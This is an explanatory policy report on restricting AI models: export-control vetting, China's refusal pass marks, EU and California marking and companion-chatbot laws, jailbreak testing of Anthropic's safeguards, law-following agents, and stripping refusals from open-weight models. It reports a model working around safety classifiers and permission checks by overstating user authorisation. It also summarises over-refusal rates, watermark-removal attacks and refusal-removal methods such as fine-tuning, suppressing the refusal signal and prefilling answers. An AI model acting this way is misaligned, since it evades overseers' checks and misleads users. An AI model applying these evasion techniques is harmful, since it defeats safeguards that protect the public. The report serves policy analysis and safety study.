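People outside the United States bear most of the other burdens. The June order treated a Canadian lawyer and a Chinese intelligence officer alike. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government, alleging that the loss of access had significantly affected its business and that the order exceeded the government's authority. HSF Kramer advises companies abroad to prepare for suddenly losing the American models they depend on. Some may switch to Chinese open-weight models,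 which have no access restrictions.

An approval process open to all nationalities may still exclude users in poorer countries. Many have no passport or international bank card, and a small firm may not appear in any register that an American provider can search. Automated checks would then reject them only because they lack paperwork. A provider could accept local documents or a reference from a university, but it would need staff to review these and has little commercial reason to hire them for customers who spend only a few dollars a month.

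Supporters of vetted access reply that limiting only the most dangerous abilities to approved users lets a company release everything else more widely. Fable 5 is good evidence for this. The public version returned to users worldwide with stronger filters, while the version with fewer safeguards remained limited to approved users. Without separate versions, Anthropic would have had to either weaken safeguards for everyone or deny defenders a powerful tool.

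The argument depends on restricting only a narrow set of models and keeping the application process open. A list of trusted partners favours large American organisations that officials already know, while a small hospital in Kenya may run the same vulnerable software as a large one in Ohio. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use an existing category for newly controlled items to publish technical criteria for the models that concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models needed restricted access. The government would still have to publish what an organisation must show to get access, or the hospital in Kenya would have no way to apply.

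## Which governments already require models to refuse or mark content?

Some governments also regulate what a model produces, regardless of who uses it. China requires public chatbots to refuse certain questions and has set minimum scores for doing so. The European Union requires AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark their output. Since December 2, 2026, it has also banned systems without adequate safeguards against producing child abuse images or sexual images of real people who have not consented. California also has a marking law and a separate law for companion chatbots.

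### China's pass marks

Seven Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), issued interim measures on generative AI that took effect on August 15, 2023. The measures forbid content such as material that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can build a model for its own staff without following them. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

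The measures did not specify how to run the assessment. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, did so in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Providers had to run a set of tests and submit the results when they filed. If they built on another company's foundation model, that company had to have already filed it. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the document sets a clear standard for the assessment.

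A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on November 1, 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). Eight fall under "socialist core values," including separatism, pornography and harm to the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* notes that the prohibitions in an earlier draft broadly matched China's 2019 rules for online content. The list of 31 risks does not name biological or chemical weapons, although TC260 had told providers in 2024 to watch for them.

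Companies need a keyword library and three banks of test questions. The standard sets minimum sizes and pass marks for them.

| | Minimum size | Updated at least | Sample tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | Weekly | None | None |
| Questions that test for risky output | 2,000 | Monthly | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
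| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything political. The questions the model should answer must cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot therefore has to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is harder than blocking a list of words.

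The 90% requirement has more legal weight than the two refusal rates, because it is in the main text and they are in an appendix marked "for reference". The whole standard is recommended, not compulsory, as the "/T" in its number shows. A company still has good reason to meet all three figures, because it needs the regulator to accept its filing and the standard exists partly to support that process.

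A model can answer 15 of the 300 prohibited questions and still pass. A model that refuses 93% of such questions in the long run would pass a 300-question test by luck about one time in ten. A bigger weakness is that companies can write their own question banks and train their models on similar questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model before retesting it. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials themselves were also questioning models, which makes it harder for companies to prepare only for their own test.

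Some duties apply to the software around the model. Providers must screen what users type and suspend service to anyone who repeatedly enters illegal content. A model that runs on a phone or laptop needs its own keyword filter, which must keep safety logs and update itself when the device goes online. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that the government can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

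### The effect on Chinese models' answers

The regulator publishes the names of filed services but not their test results, so the evidence of what the models refuse comes from outside researchers. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, they tended to give shorter and less accurate answers.

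Part of the gap could come from training data, since Chinese models learn from a censored internet. But the Chinese models also refused more often when the questions were in English, which suggests that developers added restrictions on purpose. The study cannot show how much of this was due to the AI rules. Chinese internet companies were already liable for political content long before 2023, and would probably have restricted their chatbots anyway.

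Refusal rates also depend heavily on the questions. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing models, reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 refused about 85% of 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. Neither figure can be compared directly with the 95% pass mark, because neither set of questions came from a Chinese test bank.

Refusal counts miss cases where a model answers a question by repeating the official line. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The center is part of a government that competes with China over AI, but its finding is consistent with the standard, which penalises models for refusing permitted questions about politics.

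### Labels, metadata and watermarks

Marking rules allow a model to produce content but require it to include evidence of its origin. Viewers can read a visible label, such as a caption reading "AI-generated", but they can also crop it out. Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. A digital signature can reveal tampering with the metadata, but a screenshot does not preserve the metadata. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels or a slight preference for certain words in a text. Software can detect it, often even after someone has copied or compressed the file.

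China has required AI-generated content to carry visible labels and metadata since September 1, 2025, and encourages watermarks. The accompanying compulsory standard requires the lettering of an image's label to be at least 5% as tall as the length of the image's shorter side. The metadata must identify the content as AI-generated, name the provider and include a reference number. Social-media platforms must check uploaded files for this metadata and tell viewers what they find. A provider can supply a file without the visible label if a user asks for one, but it must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling the file, and must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

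In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave systems already on the market until December 2. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or later.

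Article 50(2) requires a result but does not name a technique. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) supplies the techniques. It concludes that no single method currently meets all four requirements for most content, so companies that sign it must combine digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark. Ordinary text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and only in passages longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Detection is less reliable in shorter passages than in very long ones. Signatories may use a different technique, or only one, if they can prove that it works at least as well.

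Signatories must also offer a free tool for detecting their marks. They may limit text watermark detection to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because the results can be misleading. This is a sensible precaution, since a false result could get a student accused of cheating. But the public may then have no way to check text, the kind of AI output that people see most often.

The code relies mostly on legal terms to deal with the removal of marks. A signatory must forbid customers from removing or tampering with metadata, and must not offer tools for removing marks. For open-source models, a recommendation in the documentation is enough. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that providers cannot guarantee what later users will do.

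Even the code does not fully separate the required result from the technique used to achieve it. The code names no metadata system, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that only C2PA meets the code's criteria. C2PA is an open standard, backed by Adobe, Microsoft and others, for attaching a signed history to a file. A company that did not want to use C2PA would have to develop an equivalent system or convince a regulator that the company needs no metadata.

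The European Commission (2026) listed 95 signatories to the providers' section of the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, Midjourney or DeepSeek. The law still applies to companies that do not sign, but the Commission says they will have to show that their own measures are adequate, and authorities in different countries will assess them individually. Companies had little time to decide whether to sign, because the code appeared in June and the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which define the scope of the duty, appeared on July 20, less than two weeks before the duty began. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

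### California's licence rule

California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act of 2024, covers publicly available generators of images, video and audio with more than a million monthly users, but not text generators. In October 2025 the state delayed the law's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, the same day the EU's rules start.

A covered developer must put a hidden mark in everything the system generates and give users the option of a visible one. The hidden mark must include the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. The developer must also provide a free detection tool.

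When a developer licenses its system to another company, SB 942 requires the contract to make the licensee keep the system able to add the hidden mark. If the developer learns that the licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. For example, if a photo-editing company removes the marking code from a licensed image generator because it slows the app down, the developer can't give the company a month to fix the problem instead of revoking the licence.

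The rule makes the developer responsible for enforcement, but only against violations it knows about. SB 942 does not require it to test its licensees' products, and a developer that doesn't check them is less likely to learn of violations. Revoking a license does little to stop a licensee that has the model's weights. From January 1, 2027, the 2025 amendment also bars sites that host models for download from knowingly offering generators that fail to add the marks.

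Developers can face civil penalties of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, a small sum for a company with millions of users.

### Do the marks get used, and do they last?

Before the EU duty began, most companies did not mark their output adequately. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% visibly labelled deepfakes. These figures are a baseline for judging the law, not evidence of its failure. Repeating the study in 2027 would show whether the mandate changed anything.

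Marks can also disappear between the generator and the viewer. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora, with C2PA metadata, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description they had to open. The test used only one video, but it exposed a gap in the rules. The EU code encourages but doesn't require signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata, whereas China requires platforms to check for it.

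Watermarks survive ordinary handling better, but a determined attacker can remove them. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao et al., 2024) describes an attack that adds noise to a watermarked picture and then rebuilds it with a generative model. The attack removed one watermark from between 93% and 99% of images, while older methods removed it from at most 3%. The rebuilt pictures still looked much like the originals.

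The EU's two layers therefore protect mainly against accidents and careless users. If a platform strips the metadata, the watermark may remain. A propagandist can remove both, or use a generator that never added them. A detected mark is good evidence that a picture came from AI, but a missing mark is very weak evidence that it did not.

### Sexual images of real people and children

Some content is harmful even when it is labelled. In December 2025 and January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to produce sexualised versions of photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. The outcry helped push the EU to add a new ban to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices through the Digital Omnibus.

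The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A provider may not sell or release a system intended to make such material, for example an app that undresses strangers in photographs. The ban also covers general-purpose generators if the abusive output is both reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes to the system, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that output and correct reported misuse.

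The amendment's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaner training data, refusal training, filters and limits on use, but does not require any particular one. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Safeguards that are adequate in 2026 may therefore be inadequate in 2028. Providers must account for foreseeable attempts to get around their safeguards, but not attempts that need significant technical work.

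People and businesses that use a system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The rule on intimate images does not cover cartoons, or clothes-fitting apps that expose no intimate parts. These limits reduce the risk that a cautious provider will block ordinary nudes or medical images, but they are hard to build into a filter. No filter can determine from a photograph whether the person in it has consented. The European Union therefore expects providers of apps intended to make intimate images with consent to have a reliable way to collect and prove it.

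A developer that tests whether its model can produce child abuse images may commit a crime if the model does so. The EU ban allows such tests where national law provides a defence. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection groups carry them out. Its Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, also created an offence of possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to make child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. That offence targets purpose-built tools, so it would not by itself require the maker of a general image generator to add safeguards. Since February 2026 Britain has also had a traditional ban on users, which punishes people who create intimate images of adults without consent or ask someone else to.

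### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates chatbots designed to meet people's social needs. Operators may not offer such a chatbot without a protocol to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish it. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must state clearly that the chatbot is not human.

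SB 243 gives more protection to users whom the operator knows to be minors. The chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. An operator that does not know a user is a minor does not owe these duties, and the law does not require it to check everyone's age.

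SB 243 sets no minimum standard for how well these measures must work. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but a high number could mean either that the protocol works well or that many users are in distress. Enforcement relies heavily on users, who can sue over an injury for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A family could sue without waiting for a regulator, but only after the harm has happened.

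### How the mandates compare

| Mandate | Who sets the test | Technique or result | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's refusal rules | State standards bodies, with companies among the drafters | Both: keyword lists and pass rates | No approval for the service, and penalties under other laws |
| China's labelling rules | Government | Technique | Penalties under other laws |
| EU marking duty | Independent experts, or the provider if it can prove its method | Result in the law, techniques in the code | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
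| California's SB 942 | The developer, following industry standards | Both: a lasting mark with set contents | $5,000 per violation per day |
| EU ban on abusive images | Authorities, judging against the state of the art | Result | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| California's SB 243 | The operator, through a published protocol | Mostly procedures | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |

Only China sets a numerical target, which makes compliance easy to check. Its limit on refusing permitted questions is a good idea that other governments could adopt, since companies that fear fines will otherwise block too much. But a 95% refusal rate would be too low for the worst content. A system that refused 95% of a million attempts to generate child abuse images would still produce 50,000. The EU's phrase "reliably prevent" allows authorities to demand far more, although providers will not know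 how much more until the first decisions.

Who writes a test also affects what it measures. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft China's standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Their involvement probably made the tests practical to run, but the companies had an interest in pass marks their own models could reach. California leaves even more to companies, because SB 243 has each operator write the protocol by which others will judge it.

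So far, regulators have mostly either penalised someone other than the model's developer or relied on other laws. In February 2026, China's Cyberspace Administration announced action against more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. The campaign punished the people who posted the content. Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025 under privacy law. After the Grok images spread, the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations of X in January 2026, using their powers over online platforms. The EU had not yet banned the generators themselves.

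## How reliably can a model enforce a rule about its own use?

A model passes China's standard if it refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Developers elsewhere set their own targets. Anthropic has published detailed results, which suggest that a model can enforce a rule well when the forbidden content appears in the text of the conversation, but much less well when the rule depends on who the user is or why they are asking.

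### What each safeguard has to go on

Developers teach a model to refuse prohibited requests by training it on examples of good and bad responses to them. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse, not a rule it looks up, so it may not refuse a prohibited request unlike any in the examples. The model can check whether a user's claim to be a nurse fits the rest of the conversation, but it cannot verify the claim.

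A developer can also write a policy in ordinary language and have the model reason about how it applies. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a document it calls a constitution. Its chat product adds safety instructions in a system prompt, which the model reads before the user's first message. Written instructions can cover cases that no training example did, and the developer can revise a system prompt without retraining the model. A hospital that builds an app on the model can state in its own system prompt that all the users are staff, and the model then relies on the hospital's statement instead of the user's.

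Classifiers check the conversation from outside the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic design that evaluates each answer together with the request behind it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. The first check takes little compute because it uses the main model's internal calculations. It covers every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Both checks classify conversations by their content, without considering who the customer is.

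Account-level monitoring looks for patterns across conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives this as one reason for keeping 30 days of records, since some attacks involve many separate requests. Monitoring can connect questions asked on different days and use the results of an identity check. But it often detects a pattern only after the user has received the answers, and it cannot track anyone who continues the work on another company's model.

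### Blocked requests and wrongful refusals

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how the model performed without its classifiers. It responded safely to 94.67% of single, clearly harmful requests, and to 99.53% when given the chat product's system prompt. The prompt cut unsafe responses from about one in 19 to one in 210, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects from zero to 0.34%.

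This tradeoff is less favorable than it looks because harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones in practice. Suppose a million requests on sensitive subjects include 1,000 harmful ones. At these rates, the system prompt would prevent about 49 unsafe answers and cause about 3,400 wrongful refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the 49 answers could do.

Rules are harder for a model to enforce in long conversations. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 60% of the time (give or take 14 percentage points) without the system prompt and 94% of the time with it. Anthropic's reviewers found that in long conversations generally, the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended or relaxed a limit it had already set.

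Classifiers now require much less computation and interfere with fewer harmless requests. The early version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised the share of ordinary traffic that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to produce answers. The version that Cunningham and colleagues tried on a month of real traffic flagged 0.05% of requests. That figure includes justified refusals, so the share of harmless requests affected is smaller. This version used 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation. If that generation used about as much as the early version, the new one adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

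The classifiers in that trial covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic extended its classifiers to cybersecurity, distillation and most of biology and chemistry. The broader set diverted requests to Opus 4.8 in less than 5% of sessions on average, but some users were affected much more. Several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a diversion rate of 100% on the ProgramBench benchmark.

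Anthropic had also hidden some of Fable 5's safeguards from users, because people can probe a safeguard they can see. It later apologised, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*. It warned that making the safeguards visible would cause more harmless requests to be refused until it improved the classifiers.

### The effort needed to get past

Average refusal rates are a poor measure of how well a model resists a determined attacker, who can keep trying. Testers therefore measure how long it takes to find a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that defeats the safeguards on most prohibited questions in a field. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of government tests. The time its testers needed rose from minutes to several hours, roughly 40-fold, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still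 vulnerable, report finds* (2025). The testers still defeated the safeguards of every system they tested. Protection also varied substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, so a good result for one company's weapons filter does not show that other companies' filters, or filters for other subjects, work as well.

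The table shows more recent tests of Anthropic's systems.

| System | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Participants in Anthropic's testing programme | 1,736 hours, about 198,000 attempts | One serious weakness, no universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5 | Participants in a bug bounty | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5 | UK AI Security Institute | A brief first period | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
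| Fable 5.1, cybersecurity | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours | No complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone; four with a weaker model's help |
| Fable 5.1, cybersecurity | 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable as a weapon |
| Fable 5.1, cybersecurity questions | Gray Swan's automated attacker | 200 questions | Useful information on two |

Anthropic published all these results itself. A test that finds nothing may also only mean that the testers stopped too early. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in the testing programme found no universal jailbreak for a slightly earlier set of classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

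Evading the classifiers may also make the model's answers worse. On a set of hard science questions, one technique for evading the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%. This difference suggests that attackers could find other techniques that do less damage.

Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. The classifier therefore helps with detection as well as prevention, because someone who needs 30 hours of attempts to find a weakness leaves a long record. This works only if the developer keeps the record and has staff to read it.

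### Why rules about content are easier to build in

A classifier can learn from examples to detect forbidden content without information about who is asking. But a rule about identity or purpose depends on facts outside the conversation, and a user the rule would block has good reason to lie about them.

The figures mostly fit this explanation. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 99.90% of single harmful requests about child abuse, compared with 94.67% across all subjects. It did slightly worse overall than Opus 5, another recent Claude model, and most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs. In many of those cases, Fable 5.1 refused the explicit request but then gave practical advice meant to reduce the risk. That advice could protect someone who already uses a drug, but it could also help someone who is about to start.

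Cybersecurity is a clearer case, since attackers and defenders both look for flaws in software. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5.1 therefore depends on the type of file rather than the user's purpose. The model may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the files that customers run. Defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. A classifier can tell the two kinds of file apart, but the rule will still block some defenders and allow some attackers. A hospital checking the software in a scanner it bought may have only the compiled version, while a criminal can download the source code of any open-source program.

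The Trajectory Labs test shows that a model can help with an unacceptable project when each request is acceptable on its own. The testers reported 11 possible failures. In one, Fable 5.1 had found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the testers had obtained pieces of work that Anthropic's policy also allows, such as repairs and explanations, without revealing their overall aim. Blocking those pieces would also have blocked ordinary security work. When testers stated the aim, the safeguards stopped them.

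Claims about identity are a more direct problem. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards, accepted claims of authorization that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Further training could make a model more sceptical, but it would then refuse more people who were telling the truth.

False alarms also increase when dangerous and ordinary content overlap. The narrow weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of requests, while Fable 5's broader set affected up to 5% of sessions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious. But Anthropic chose the broader set because it no longer trusted a narrow filter to separate dangerous biology from medical research. A rule about content is therefore easy to build in only if few people have a good reason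 to want it.

### When an answer is an export

To enforce export law, a model has to judge the content of its output, the user's identity and the user's purpose. The Commerce Department controls the "technology" needed to make or use listed items, and the State Department controls "technical data" about weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that neither definition depends on whether an engineer or a model produced the information.

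The Law Reform Institute, which carried out the research behind that article, tested publicly available models from four leading American developers with the help of an ITAR specialist. Every model answered straightforward questions with information that ITAR probably controls, in at least one weapons category. Nobody built the items to check the answers, so some of the information may have been wrong. The test shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

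Suppose a user asks how to manufacture a controlled radar component. The answer may need no licence if the user is a Canadian in Canada. Giving the same answer to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and the law may forbid giving it to a Russian in Russia at all. To tell these cases apart, the model would need the following facts.

| Fact | Can the model establish it? |
|---|---|
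| Whether the regulations cover the information | Partly, by comparing it with the published lists |
| Whether the information is already public | Partly, by searching for it |
| The user's nationality and residence status | No |
| The user's location | No, since users can disguise it |
| Whether a licence or exemption applies | Only with access to reliable licence records |
| What the user will do with the information | No |

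Models are improving at legal classification. In IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to classify sample items under the Commerce Department's rules. The results were promising, and the model identified an Nvidia board from a photograph. But it sometimes relied on hints in the question, and the researchers want tests with more realistic documents. They also consider any error unacceptable in official work. Having a person check the model's classifications would not save labour, because checking a classification takes as much effort as making one.

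It is hard for a model to judge whether information is publicly available. Under ITAR, information counts as public only if it was released through certain channels, such as bookshops, libraries or university research, while the Commerce Department's rules also accept an unrestricted website. A model can find a published source, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. It can also combine scattered public facts into instructions that nobody has published, and giving those instructions to one user does not make them public.

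The model must either trust what it is told about the other facts or get them from another source. An account system could supply a verified nationality, and a company could connect its licence records, but then those systems would be enforcing the rule as much as the model. The user's purpose would still be unknown. SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* notes that purpose can matter even for information that isn't on any control list.

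Just Security argues that the exporter is normally the company that develops the model and provides access to it, not the user who asks the question. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could still be liable if a user tricked the model. This reading is consistent with BIS's older opinions on remote access, which assumed that customers received no controlled technology and so do not cover answers that contain it. Mayer Brown suggests that even the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may have been an attempt to control dangerous outputs, not models in general. If so, the order was too broad, since it restricted every answer to a foreign user, including harmless ones. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* identifies a more basic mismatch between export law, which deals with individual transfers between known parties, and hosted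 models, which anyone can use at any time.

A developer could comply by blocking every answer that might be controlled, but the lists cover so much of aerospace, computing and manufacturing that the model would lose much of its value to lawful users. Just Security instead recommends the strictest safeguards for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible expectations elsewhere. For those few technologies, the practical course is to refuse everyone, including Americans with a right to the information, and serve approved engineers through a separate, vetted version. This rule is less accurate about who may receive the information, but a classifier can apply it.

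Testing such a system also raises a legal problem. ITAR, the US arms export regulations, requires permission for almost any release of technical data to a foreign person. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that even informal discussions with foreign nationals can be a problem when researchers evaluate whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

### Agents designed to follow the law

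Writing a separate filter for every law would take too long. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general approach for AI agents, which it defines as systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. Developers would design agents to refuse to act illegally, even when the person in charge tells them to. The agents would read statutes and court decisions directly, so nobody would have to translate the law into computer code first.

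The proposal extends to AI the old principle that human employees and agents have no duty to obey an unlawful instruction. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical assessment of the idea, describes this as orthodox agency law applied to a new kind of agent. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that, without it, a government that replaced its staff with obedient software would lose the officials who might have refused an illegal order.

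They want a mandate because penalties after the event may not work. Violations by agents may be hard to detect or to trace to a cause, a company may be unable to pay damages, and legal immunities often protect governments and officials from lawsuits. They recommend that an agent reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before a government uses it in a sensitive role. They are less certain about private companies, which might only have to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. They also suggest that AI chips could refuse to run agents without a certificate, although this would face the same difficulties as other controls on what a chip may run.

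Many details remain unresolved. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions but does not report a consensus.

Law is often vague, so an agent that follows its own reading might reach conclusions that no court would accept. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, as long as it ignores improper influences such as bribery. This works less well for the many rules on government conduct that never come before a court.

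A widely used model that misreads a statute could also repeat the mistake for millions of people, whereas a lawyer who misreads it misleads her own clients. Even a model that obeys the law correctly poses a risk, because one judge's unusual ruling could change the behaviour of every agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest having a panel of randomly chosen judges decide such disputes.

O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open which laws an agent should follow, and laws conflict. An American court may order a company to hand over records that European privacy law forbids it to transfer, and an agent told to obey the law cannot satisfy both. They prefer law to a company's own values partly because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes over it. That argument is much weaker for China's rules on political answers. Somebody would still have to decide whose law comes first,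 and for an agent used worldwide that would be a political decision.

Many offences also depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for example, usually requires knowledge that a statement is false, and it is unclear whether a model has such knowledge in the legal sense. O'Keefe and colleagues' practical answer is to judge the act alone, so that an agent would never make a false statement to obtain someone's property. This turns a rule about intent into one about content, at least for the agent's own conduct. It does not reveal the user's intent, and an agent that understood export law perfectly would still not know whether the user was Canadian.

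Laws written for people may also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that actions harmless from one person may do damage when agents perform them at great speed and scale. Its example is large numbers of agents learning to get around the rules against manipulating financial markets.

Some early evidence on whether agents stay within their permissions comes from Anthropic, which monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and a few similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task. At a rate just below 0.01%, 100 million outputs would still include almost 10,000 such cases.

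The proposal is most practical in government, where its supporters most want it. A public agency knows who its staff are, can connect an AI agent to official records, and mostly answers to one country's law. People would still disagree about whose reading of that law the agent should follow. The US president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require agents to refuse to follow one.

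## What remains of built-in restrictions when model weights can be downloaded?

When someone downloads a model's weights, the filters and account checks stay on the developer's servers. The only restrictions left are those trained into the model, and the user can change those too. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), developers who publish weights permanently lose the ability to detect misuse, repair safeguards in copies already downloaded, control who has access or withdraw the model.

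### How a model loses its refusals

Training a model to refuse requests changes its behaviour but erases little of what it has learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites research that describes such training as a thin "wrapper" around the model's remaining abilities. A user can fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Safeguards that developers add late in training have typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the weights.

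Removing built-in restrictions from a downloaded model costs little. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues cut the refusal rate of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1% with a single graphics processor and less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Some attacks need no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes one that suppresses the internal signal associated with refusal and another that writes the opening words of the model's answer. Once one person has altered a model, they can publish it so that others don't have to repeat the work.

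Tech Policy Press reports that removing the safeguards sometimes takes minutes. In its account, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model for help making a dangerous virus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused the request, but it doesn't show that the instructions would have worked.

Some open models need little alteration before they will help with hacking. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, would help develop software exploits with its safeguards still in place.

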